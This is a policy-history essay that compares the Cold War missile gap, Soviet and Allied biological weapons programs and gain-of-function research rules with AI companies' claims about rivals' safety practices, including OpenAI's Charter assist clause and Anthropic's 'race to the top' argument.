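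The analysts could reply that the U-2, an American spy plane, had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. They reasoned that a lack of firm evidence did not prove that no missiles had been deployed. This was true, but it justified a wide range that included very small numbers, while the main estimate for mid-1961 started at 140. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further and claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

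The armed services had budgets at stake too. A high estimate of the Soviet force helped the Air Force justify a large force of its own, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money and had reason to prefer a low estimate. Every service's figures suited its interests, but the Army's and Navy's were much closer to the truth, so a motive to exaggerate or play down a threat does not by itself show that an estimate is wrong. The CIA had no missile force to pay for, yet its August 1960 forecast of the Soviet force in mid-1961 was more than 37 times too high.

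Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than making Americans believe in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The same evidence in London

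British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, including data from American radars, but their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. The comparison helps show how much of the American error came from assumptions.

*Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) follows the reports of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed foreign threats for the British government. In May 1959 the committee reported that the Soviet Union was slowing its ICBM program to give priority to space vehicles. In April 1960 it thought the missile might be in limited production and ready for service in 1961 or 1962. In February 1960 the Americans had forecast 140–200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961.

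The Americans had also considered the space explanation. In August 1959 the CIA asked its expert panel how likely it was that the Soviet Union was favoring space flight over missiles. The panel still concluded that 400 to 500 ICBMs could be operational by late 1962. The British generally expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it, so they treated a series of successful tests as weaker evidence of a large force.

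British analysts were not better than the Americans at judging every kind of Soviet weapon. In May 1959 the committee thought the Soviet Union might even have "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962, but it had 38 launchers in the middle of that year. For most of the period, British analysts also did relatively poorly on the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Britain. The September 1961 American estimate, published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, says the evidence that overturned the American ICBM forecast that year "strongly supports" the American estimate for medium-range missiles.

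Different interests may also explain part of the British success. Field Marshal Gerald Templer, who reviewed British military intelligence in 1960, wrote that no air force could be dispassionate about rockets that threatened its reason for existing, implying that the Royal Air Force would play down Soviet missiles to protect its bombers. The American Air Force wanted ICBMs of its own, so it had the opposite incentive. The British Air Ministry rejected Templer's charge, but if he was right, some of Britain's accuracy came from a bias that happened to favor the right answer.

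### Leaks, hearings and a lost spy plane

The estimates were secret, but parts of them leaked. In August 1958 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, took Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM and was more likely to get a large order if the Soviet missile force was large. He told Dulles that the CIA, which had counted only six Soviet missile tests, was missing others.

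Lanphier was right that a count of six missile tests was hard to reconcile with a forecast of 100 missiles deployed within a year or two. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. He concluded that the test count was too low, but a committee looked into his claim and found nothing to support it. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff came to accept that the forecast needed correcting instead.

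Symington then told President Dwight Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. Eisenhower knew about the U-2 flights and an American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, but never told Congress about either. The administration's critics therefore heard officials deny the gap without hearing their evidence.

The administration's statements made matters worse. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 Gates, his successor, said there was no gap and explained the new method of estimating. A week later, two Senate committees under Lyndon Johnson asked Dulles why the method had changed. The new method was sounder, but the senators were skeptical.

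Dulles, angry about the hearing, ordered a more intensive search. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that the CIA had sent to photograph suspected missile bases. Parkinson and Potter attribute the loss directly to the missile-gap controversy. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which had been the United States' best means of resolving the dispute.

### Did Kennedy misuse the claim?

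John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, made the missile gap a theme of his campaign. According to the Arms Control Association, he said on television in October that by the early 1960s the Soviet Union would lead in "those very decisive weapons of war".

Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on July 23, 1960, and Soviet missiles were one of the subjects. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Day uses a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower to disprove the common story that Kennedy did not see the secret intelligence until he became president.

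Critics say Kennedy exploited a false alarm. In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, Preble (2004) argues that Kennedy owed his victory largely to fears of Soviet superiority, and that his administration kept the myth alive to justify a military build-up. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, finds that Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, and objects that he implied a new president could change the underlying strategic situation.

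Kennedy's position can reasonably be defended. Day, who does not defend the Air Force figures, thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much of the Soviet Union remained unexamined. The historian Tim Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library, pointed out that Soviet leaders acted as if they were ahead, especially over Berlin. A president without good intelligence could not safely announce that they were bluffing. Kennedy once acknowledged the uncertainty and said that if the country were to err, "I want us to err on the side of security."

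The July briefing does not show that Kennedy knew the claim was false. The CIA was then forecasting about 150 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, and Stoertz found that its estimate was "substantially unchanged" at the time of the election. A better-supported criticism is that Kennedy presented a disputed forecast as settled fact. In preferring to err on the side of security, he also assumed that building too many missiles was the safer mistake, but whether it was safer depends on how the other side responds.

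On a secret White House recording, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara blamed the myth of a missile gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". President Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it.

### What the satellites settled

Corona, a secret American satellite program, returned its first usable film in August 1960. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird, but provided no direct evidence about deployed ICBMs. A satellite launched in December took the first pictures of an ICBM site.

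These early pictures left most of the question open. In February 1961, according to the Military Wiki, McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. That month Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the CIA's estimates, admitted in a draft note that the evidence on deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal" and that nobody knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

One clear photograph can prove that a missile base exists, but to show that there was no large force, the analysts had to examine every region where missiles might be based. Better photographs from June 1961 onward showed that many suspected bases either were not missile sites or were barely under construction.

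Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, provided further evidence in May 1961, when he reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the great ICBM program hardly existed. In Parkinson and Potter's view, his word alone would not have settled the matter, but it weakened the assumption that the SS-6 would be widely deployed. In a 1961 memorandum in the State Department's published records, American intelligence officials traced their error to a belief in "a relatively steady though deliberately paced program" of deployment.

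On September 21, 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers and predicted little growth in the coming months. Even the reduced estimate was too high. Air Force intelligence still dissented, expecting a much faster build-up. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped to promote the missile gap, published the main findings in the Washington Post.

### Did the United States stop building?

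The Arms Control Association finds that the United States had at least as many deployed ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the alleged missile gap. The first American ICBMs, Atlas missiles, were ready in September 1959.

The United States kept building missiles after the correction. Early in his presidency, while the estimates were still falling, Kennedy won two additional appropriations that together raised the defense budget by more than 15%, according to Preble. The country went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the next generation of ICBMs, although the Soviet Union had only 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

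Better intelligence may have kept the United States from building even more missiles. Gresham writes in Warfare History Network that the Strategic Air Command had pressed for some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times as many as the country built. Bird and Bird credit the 1961 estimate with giving the government a new basis for planning its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963.

The Soviet Union eventually built a large force. In a 1963 estimate, since published by the State Department, American analysts expected 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, somewhat more than they had once forecast for 1961. It is hard to say how much of this was a response to American building. Soviet engineers were already testing two new ICBMs by April 1961, so some growth was coming anyway. But American analysts in the 1960s then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet buildup. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force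 Development* finds that they failed to recognize what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

Thielmann writes that over the next three decades the United States often tried to close other perceived strategic gaps, only to learn much later that the Soviet Union had been struggling to catch up. He finds that forecasts after the Cold War still confused what countries could do with what they would do. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. Intelligence agencies added "most likely" forecasts the following year, but still gave more prominence to what those countries could do.

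### How far the comparison goes

The missile gap was a claim about the number of missiles, and missile bases are large, stay in one place and can be seen from orbit. Whether an AI developer is careful depends on things like whether its staff run a safety evaluation and what they do if the result is bad. Satellite photographs of a data center don't show whether staff skipped a test.

In October 1960 one of the Soviet Union's new ICBMs exploded at the test range, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the missile forces had died in an air crash. Over the following months, American analysts used unusual flights into the area, a three-month halt in testing and reports from secret sources to establish that there had been a disaster and that a missile had probably malfunctioned. They could not tell from this evidence how careful the engineers had been.

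Claims about a rival's missiles and claims about a rival's safety practices also support different conclusions. If the Soviet Union had been about to deploy 500 ICBMs, American bombers would have been in danger, and building missiles that could survive an attack would have been a sensible response. The United States could hope to deter a Soviet attack by threatening to retaliate, but it cannot deter an AI accident in the same way, because a careless developer does not choose to have one.

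## What happened when governments pointed to rivals' work on germs?

Governments could eventually use satellites to count missile bases, but from the outside a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. They have often had to guess at each other's work on disease, and some have built weapons programs partly because of those guesses. Most of their claims were about a rival's capability or intent. The recent dispute over research that makes pathogens more dangerous is closer to the argument about AI, because the main question is whether foreign laboratories are less careful.

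### Preparing for a German attack

During the Second World War, Britain, Canada and the United States worked together on biological weapons, largely because they feared that Germany would use them first. The fear had some basis. *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, a declassified American report, describes how German agents in the United States infected horses and cattle bound for the Allies in 1915, and others tried to infect the Romanian army's cavalry horses. According to the report, these cases were the basis for much of what people wrote about biological warfare between 1916 and 1941. They proved that Germany had once been willing to use germs against animals, but not that it had a biological weapons program in 1940.

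In 1934, the journalist Wickham Steed published what he said were German documents about secret germ warfare experiments in the London and Paris underground railways. Their authenticity remains doubtful, but by 1936 a British government committee was studying the subject. Britain set up a research group at Porton Down in 1940 and later stockpiled infected cattle feed so that it could retaliate. The United States began its own program in 1942.

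The German program the Allies feared barely existed. Hitler decided against an official one, and Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau* calls his reasons "not entirely clear". Research continued at more than one German institute, but Germany never tried to match what the Allies had. Japan, meanwhile, was attacking Chinese cities with plague and cholera.

The Allies could fairly answer that they had no way of knowing this in 1940, and that being unprepared might have done far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. But the American program's original justification ended when Germany surrendered in 1945, and the United States went on developing biological weapons until 1969, by then with the Soviet Union as the rival.

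### The Soviet program and the American one that had ended

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. At the end of 1971, while diplomats were completing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a "massive expansion" of its own program, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty and violated it the entire time it was a party.

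Many of the scientists who did this work believed the Americans were cheating too. One was Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that housed much of the program. He later wrote that he had believed it for most of his career. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons program.

American intelligence had encouraged this belief. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) recounts how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans, passed Moscow false information that the United States had a hidden biological weapons program. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, asks whether the deception backfired.

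Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet program, call it "a horrendous mistake". But *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of their book, reports that they say only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The timing is consistent with a larger effect, since the false reports came in the late 1960s and the program's expansion followed in 1971.

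The expansion may have had other causes. The Virtual Biosecurity Center attributes the program's survival to a small group of senior scientists and military officials, who had their own reasons to keep it going. The sincere belief of people like Alibek also doesn't reveal much about why the program grew. Members of the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the decisions, according to CSWMD, a research center at the US National Defense University, and Biopreparat's scientists learned about the planning from military colleagues. Leaders who intended to break a treaty would have had good reason to tell their staff that the other side was already breaking it. Without more of the leaders' own records, we can say only that American disinformation may have helped a program that already had powerful supporters.

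Western governments were right to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program. In 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory. A leading Soviet scientist from the program defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) translates internal documents that show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up while the United States and Britain protested. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program.

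For about ten years, the accusers were right but could not prove it to a neutral observer. Anyone who dismissed the charge because the evidence was incomplete, or because the accuser was a Cold War rival, was wrong.

Other accusations from the same period did not hold up. During the Korean War, China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of germ warfare. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, a Wilson Center paper by Leitenberg, concludes that the charges were "a grand piece of political theater". In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", to its allies in Southeast Asia. Independent scientists later found that the yellow spots in the samples were mostly bee droppings. The American government was right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain at about the same time, so its general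 reputation for honesty would have been a poor guide to either claim.

Even after its suspicions proved correct, the United States did not restart its own biological weapons program. Its nuclear weapons could already deter a Soviet attack, and a stockpile of germs would not have protected anyone from Soviet germs. American officials responded with protests, defensive research and requests to visit Soviet sites.

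### When defense looks like offense

The convention lets a country keep dangerous germs in types and quantities that it can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same experiment may be legal or illegal depending on why someone does it. To test a vaccine or a detector, researchers need to know what an attack might look like, and the surest way to find out is to produce some of the same material an attacker would.

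In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that came close to this line. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The Pentagon was also planning to reproduce a modified bacterium that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

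Critics, including some former officials, argued that the bomb might violate the treaty. The treaty's exception for protective purposes applies to germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile use. The critics also objected that the United States had not mentioned the projects in the declarations that members exchange each year to build trust, and said it would have protested loudly if another country had done the same work.

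Officials replied that all three projects were defensive and consistent with the treaty. The bomb lacked a fuse and other parts that a working weapon needs, and the Nevada plant had produced only harmless microbes. They could add that the threat was real, because the Soviet program had existed.

The officials' reply was plausible to someone who already trusted the American government. A Russian or Iranian analyst could not confirm it, and could have pointed out that Soviet officials had also described their laboratories as defensive or civilian. A defensive program can therefore alarm a rival even when everyone in it is sincere. More openness would have reduced the suspicion, but it would also have revealed to potential attackers which weaknesses the researchers had found.

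### A treaty without inspectors

An early British draft of the convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text that dropped both, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. Countries can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto any action, including an investigation of itself.

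In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let each other's experts visit biological sites. They also planned a joint search for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose. Inspectors can observe such a mismatch, but not the intentions of a site's staff.

Even the record of the visits is uncertain. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five non-military Russian sites, starting in November 1992 (Hansard, 1994). In 1999 another minister put the number at four and listed visits only in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). The omission of the 1992 visit may explain the difference.

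The visits let outsiders see parts of a network that the Soviet Union had hidden for almost two decades, and Russian teams visited American and British sites in turn. But the outsiders never got into Russia's military laboratories, where any remaining weapons work was most likely to be, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s. Access to civilian sites could therefore raise or settle questions about those sites, but could not show that Russia had ended its program.

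Members of the convention meanwhile began negotiating a protocol that would have given every country a similar right. It provided for visits to randomly chosen sites and rapid investigations of suspected weapons work, as Klotz (2019) describes. The United States withdrew from the talks in 2001, arguing that nobody could verify whether a country was developing biological weapons, and the Obama administration later took the same position. The doubt was reasonable, because a weapons laboratory can be small, use ordinary equipment and be cleaned before inspectors arrive. American drug companies also worried about their trade secrets. According to the New York Times, the United States rejected the protocol partly to keep the defensive projects secret.

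Supporters of inspections could answer that imperfect visits still make cheating harder and more expensive. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that negotiators failed to agree on a system strong enough to give countries confidence in each other's compliance. The treaty's members returned to the subject in December 2023. Revill's *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) reports that they discussed tools that had not been available in the 1990s, including open-source investigation and microbial forensics, which can help trace where a germ came from. Dando and Whitby (2025) still thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened quickly. They thought that strengthening it would probably require declarations, visits and inspections like those of the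 Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Do restrictions send risky research abroad?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Much of it is routine, but a small part could produce a pathogen able to start a pandemic. The modern dispute began in 2011, when an American advisory board reviewed two studies that had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. The board first recommended withholding details, but in March 2012 it voted unanimously to publish one paper and 12–6 to publish the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for a year.

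Opponents of stricter American rules on gain-of-function research often say that the work will happen somewhere worse. Giordano and DiEuliis argue in *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (2025) that a domestic ban cannot bind other countries and may create opportunities for "competitor and adversarial nations". Some researchers told Undark, for *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), that the United States was restricting its own science because of alleged safety lapses thousands of miles away. This closely resembles the argument in AI policy that rivals' safety practices are a reason for lighter regulation. Giordano and DiEuliis, however, propose tighter biosafety requirements and a global oversight body instead of a ban.

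Whether restrictions increase the overall danger depends on how much research moves abroad and how much riskier it is there. Suppose a rule stops a set of equally dangerous experiments in American laboratories, but a share f of them goes ahead abroad, where each is r times as likely to cause an outbreak. The rule increases the total risk only if f × r is greater than 1. More than a third of the experiments would have to move if each were three times as likely to cause an outbreak abroad, and more than two-thirds if each were 1.5 times as likely.

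There is little evidence about how much of the research one country abandons is taken up by its rivals. Giordano and DiEuliis give no figures. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, identified about 7,000 papers published from 2000 to mid-2022. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53% of them and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%, with some papers counted for both countries. So China clearly has scientists who could take up work that Americans abandon. But the figures are totals for the whole period, so they cannot show whether any research moved abroad when Washington paused funding in 2014. They also leave out papers in languages other than English and include experiments that weaken pathogens.

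In reaction to the 2014 pause, a bird flu researcher named Sutton told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research, the NZ Herald reports. If many researchers had reacted like this, some of the work would have ended instead of moving abroad, but a single case cannot show how common the reaction was. Officials have had time to find out more. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) describes interviews with 86 researchers, officials and others for the government's own risk assessment, which partly concerned the proliferation of this research.

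Doing the research can also lead other laboratories to do it. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that the framework for that assessment listed proliferation as a danger of the research itself, since more of it might take place in "different settings with varying biosafety standards". The winner of an AI race might be able to stop a careless rival, but completing an experiment doesn't stop another laboratory from repeating it, and publishing the results may help that laboratory do so.

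The United States has sometimes paid for the work abroad. For example, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2022) ask when the United States should do such research in countries with less strict rules. In cases like this, an American restriction could reduce risky work done under weaker rules.

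The evidence about r is not much better. Giordano and DiEuliis think an accident at the Wuhan laboratory probably led to COVID-19, but Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no source that identified an outbreak definitively caused by gain-of-function research of concern. But one of the eight experts GAO interviewed believed that such research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

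American laboratories have had serious accidents too. In 2014, leading government laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly one, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. These lapses are a reason not to assume that American laboratories are much safer than foreign ones, though they do not show that the risks are equal.

### American policy since 2014

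Those accidents led the government to pause funding in October 2014 for some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Epstein notes that the pause covered every federal agency, so that nobody would think one agency could fund what another could not. It therefore addressed the risk that work would move from one agency to another, but it did not bind private funders or foreign governments.

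| Date | Policy | Treatment of research that might move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Covers all federal agencies, but not private or foreign money |
| December 2017 | The health department replaces its pause with case-by-case review | Same limits |
| May 2024 | Review extends to a wider range of research | Still covers only government-funded work |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspends funding for dangerous work | Also orders an end to such funding in "countries of concern" |
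| July 2026 | Ban on funding dangerous work anywhere | Also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern |

The review system that began in 2017 handled only four projects in seven years. Reviewers approved two after changes, allowed the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens the policy was meant to catch. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the system missed most of the relevant work. Anyone who argues that American oversight makes research in the United States safer has to address the second possibility.

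The May 2025 order raised the concern that dangerous research could lead to more work on pathogens "in settings without adequate safeguards", as quoted in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*. China was the only country of concern the order named, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects in June, but the government missed its deadlines for a permanent policy, as Reason (2025) reported in September.

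That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad and encourages other countries to stop the work too. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the earlier suspension continues until the new system is in place. The policy rests on much the same belief about foreign laboratories as the displacement argument but leads to the opposite conclusion, that the United States should withhold its money where oversight is weak and not loosen its own rules to keep the research at home.

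The policy bars federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, no matter how safe the laboratory is. In other countries with inadequate oversight, an agency may still fund research that could pose a threat if it first assesses the risk and the institution's ability to supervise the work. NIH's director describes this second rule more strictly than the policy's text does. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) says that the policy prohibits high-risk work in countries without adequate oversight.

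The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines the restricted research too broadly and will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead. GAO's experts were evenly divided on the benefits a ban would put at risk, with four saying that such research had helped produce vaccines and treatments and four disagreeing.

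Some of the work could also move to private laboratories inside the United States. Institutions that take federal money must report dangerous research they fund from other sources. The policy only encourages wholly private laboratories to adopt similar oversight, though those that don't may be denied federal funding later. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop dangerous research in those laboratories.

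## What have AI companies said about each other's safety?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began partly because their founders distrusted a company that was already building AI. Some of their complaints were about carelessness, but others were about who would control the technology, and one founder objected that a rival kept it secret.

### OpenAI's founders and Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (The Verge Today, 2024). Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI company in London, in 2014. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and OpenAI opened that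 December. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made much of this correspondence public.

Altman's email gives no evidence that Google was careless. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new project, but he also thought the safest future was one where individuals all had their own AI. He seems to have objected to Google mainly because a single company would hold too much power.

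Musk made a stronger claim in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is a claim about intent, and the email contains no example of DeepMind's words or actions to support it. Musk was answering a question about pay, and he concluded that OpenAI should spend whatever it took to hire the best researchers. Three days earlier he had written that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Kennedy reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles, and both arguments are open to the objection that the competitor may respond.

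China soon gave the founders another reason to change course. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Chinese plans for AI and commented that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project.

By then the founders had also begun to worry about one another. An associate of Musk's wrote in notes from August 2017 that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, insisted that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says the negotiations over a for-profit structure ended when the others refused to give Musk full control. That is one side's account of a dispute in court, but the notes support its claim that the disagreement was about control.

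### The companies founded against OpenAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). One of them, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 (The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

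Unlike Altman's remark about Google, this claim was about safety practices, and it came from people who had seen those practices from the inside. But outsiders could not see what they had seen, and people who leave to start a competitor gain if others think their old employer is careless. The claim also didn't settle what the founders should do next. They could have done only safety research or campaigned for regulation, but they eventually chose to build frontier models.

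xAI began with a different complaint. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. The Verge Today traces the break to his anger that Altman kept OpenAI's most advanced AI closed on the grounds that it was too dangerous to release. Musk was therefore objecting to something that OpenAI presented as a precaution. He may have thought the safety reason was a pretext, but he had once accepted it himself. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that publishing everything could help "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer. Musk replied, "Yup."

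OpenAI gives a less flattering account of Musk's motives. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes the company's statement that Musk "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". Neither account contains much evidence about how carefully OpenAI tested its models.

Altman's email had proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Eight years later, distrust of OpenAI had led to the founding of two alternatives to it. Each group of founders may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each also gave the existing developers another competitor.

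### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

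The clause reverses the rival-safety argument by making a rival's care a reason to stop racing. To apply it, OpenAI would have to judge that the rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI. The Charter names no outside judge, and it suggests a probability for judging how close the rival is but no test for its values or precautions. A company that wanted to keep racing would only have to decide that the rival's values or precautions fell short, and it could sincerely believe this.

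The clause also gives little help in a close race, because it covers a project that nears AGI "before we do" but not two companies that would both pass the two-year test. Elsewhere, the Charter says OpenAI must itself be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The two commitments are compatible if OpenAI leads until a worthy rival overtakes it, but a company organized around leading may be slow to notice that it has been overtaken.

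OpenAI later used the clause as a reason for others to trust it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) leaves the clause out of *Our principles*, a statement from April. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may overstate the change, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the new statement does not revoke it. But Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and he does not mention the clause.

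He writes instead that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do this without first deciding that a rival deserved to win. But the statement doesn't specify what would trigger this collaboration, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

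### The race to the top

Anthropic defends developing frontier AI by appealing to what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In his September essay, he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes a middle way in which Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and AI companies would come to compete on safety.

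Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the aim is not to finish a safe AI before less careful developers finish an unsafe one. If so, the race to the top differs from the usual argument for outrunning a careless rival, because it works by setting an example that lowers b, the risk if the rival finishes first, rather than by raising p, the chance that the more careful side finishes first.

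Anthropic's presence at the frontier can still do harm if another strong competitor makes every developer hurry. Suppose Anthropic has a 0.6 chance of finishing first, and its example cuts its rivals' risk of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.15. The total risk then falls by 0.4 × 0.05, or two percentage points. If the added haste raises every developer's risk by more than two points, the harm outweighs the benefit of Anthropic's example.

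One of the defense's three parts is that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. OpenAI likewise says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Any frontier developer can make this argument, so it better supports having at least one careful company at the frontier than adding another.

Amodei also points to Anthropic's influence over rules, saying it played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this claim from Amodei's October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had pointed out that Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and in his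 November essay he says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

The third part is the example itself, which Amodei says spreads partly through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

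This is plausible, since frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the claim comes from the company whose strategy it supports, and the passage names neither the practices nor the companies. A company may also become interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

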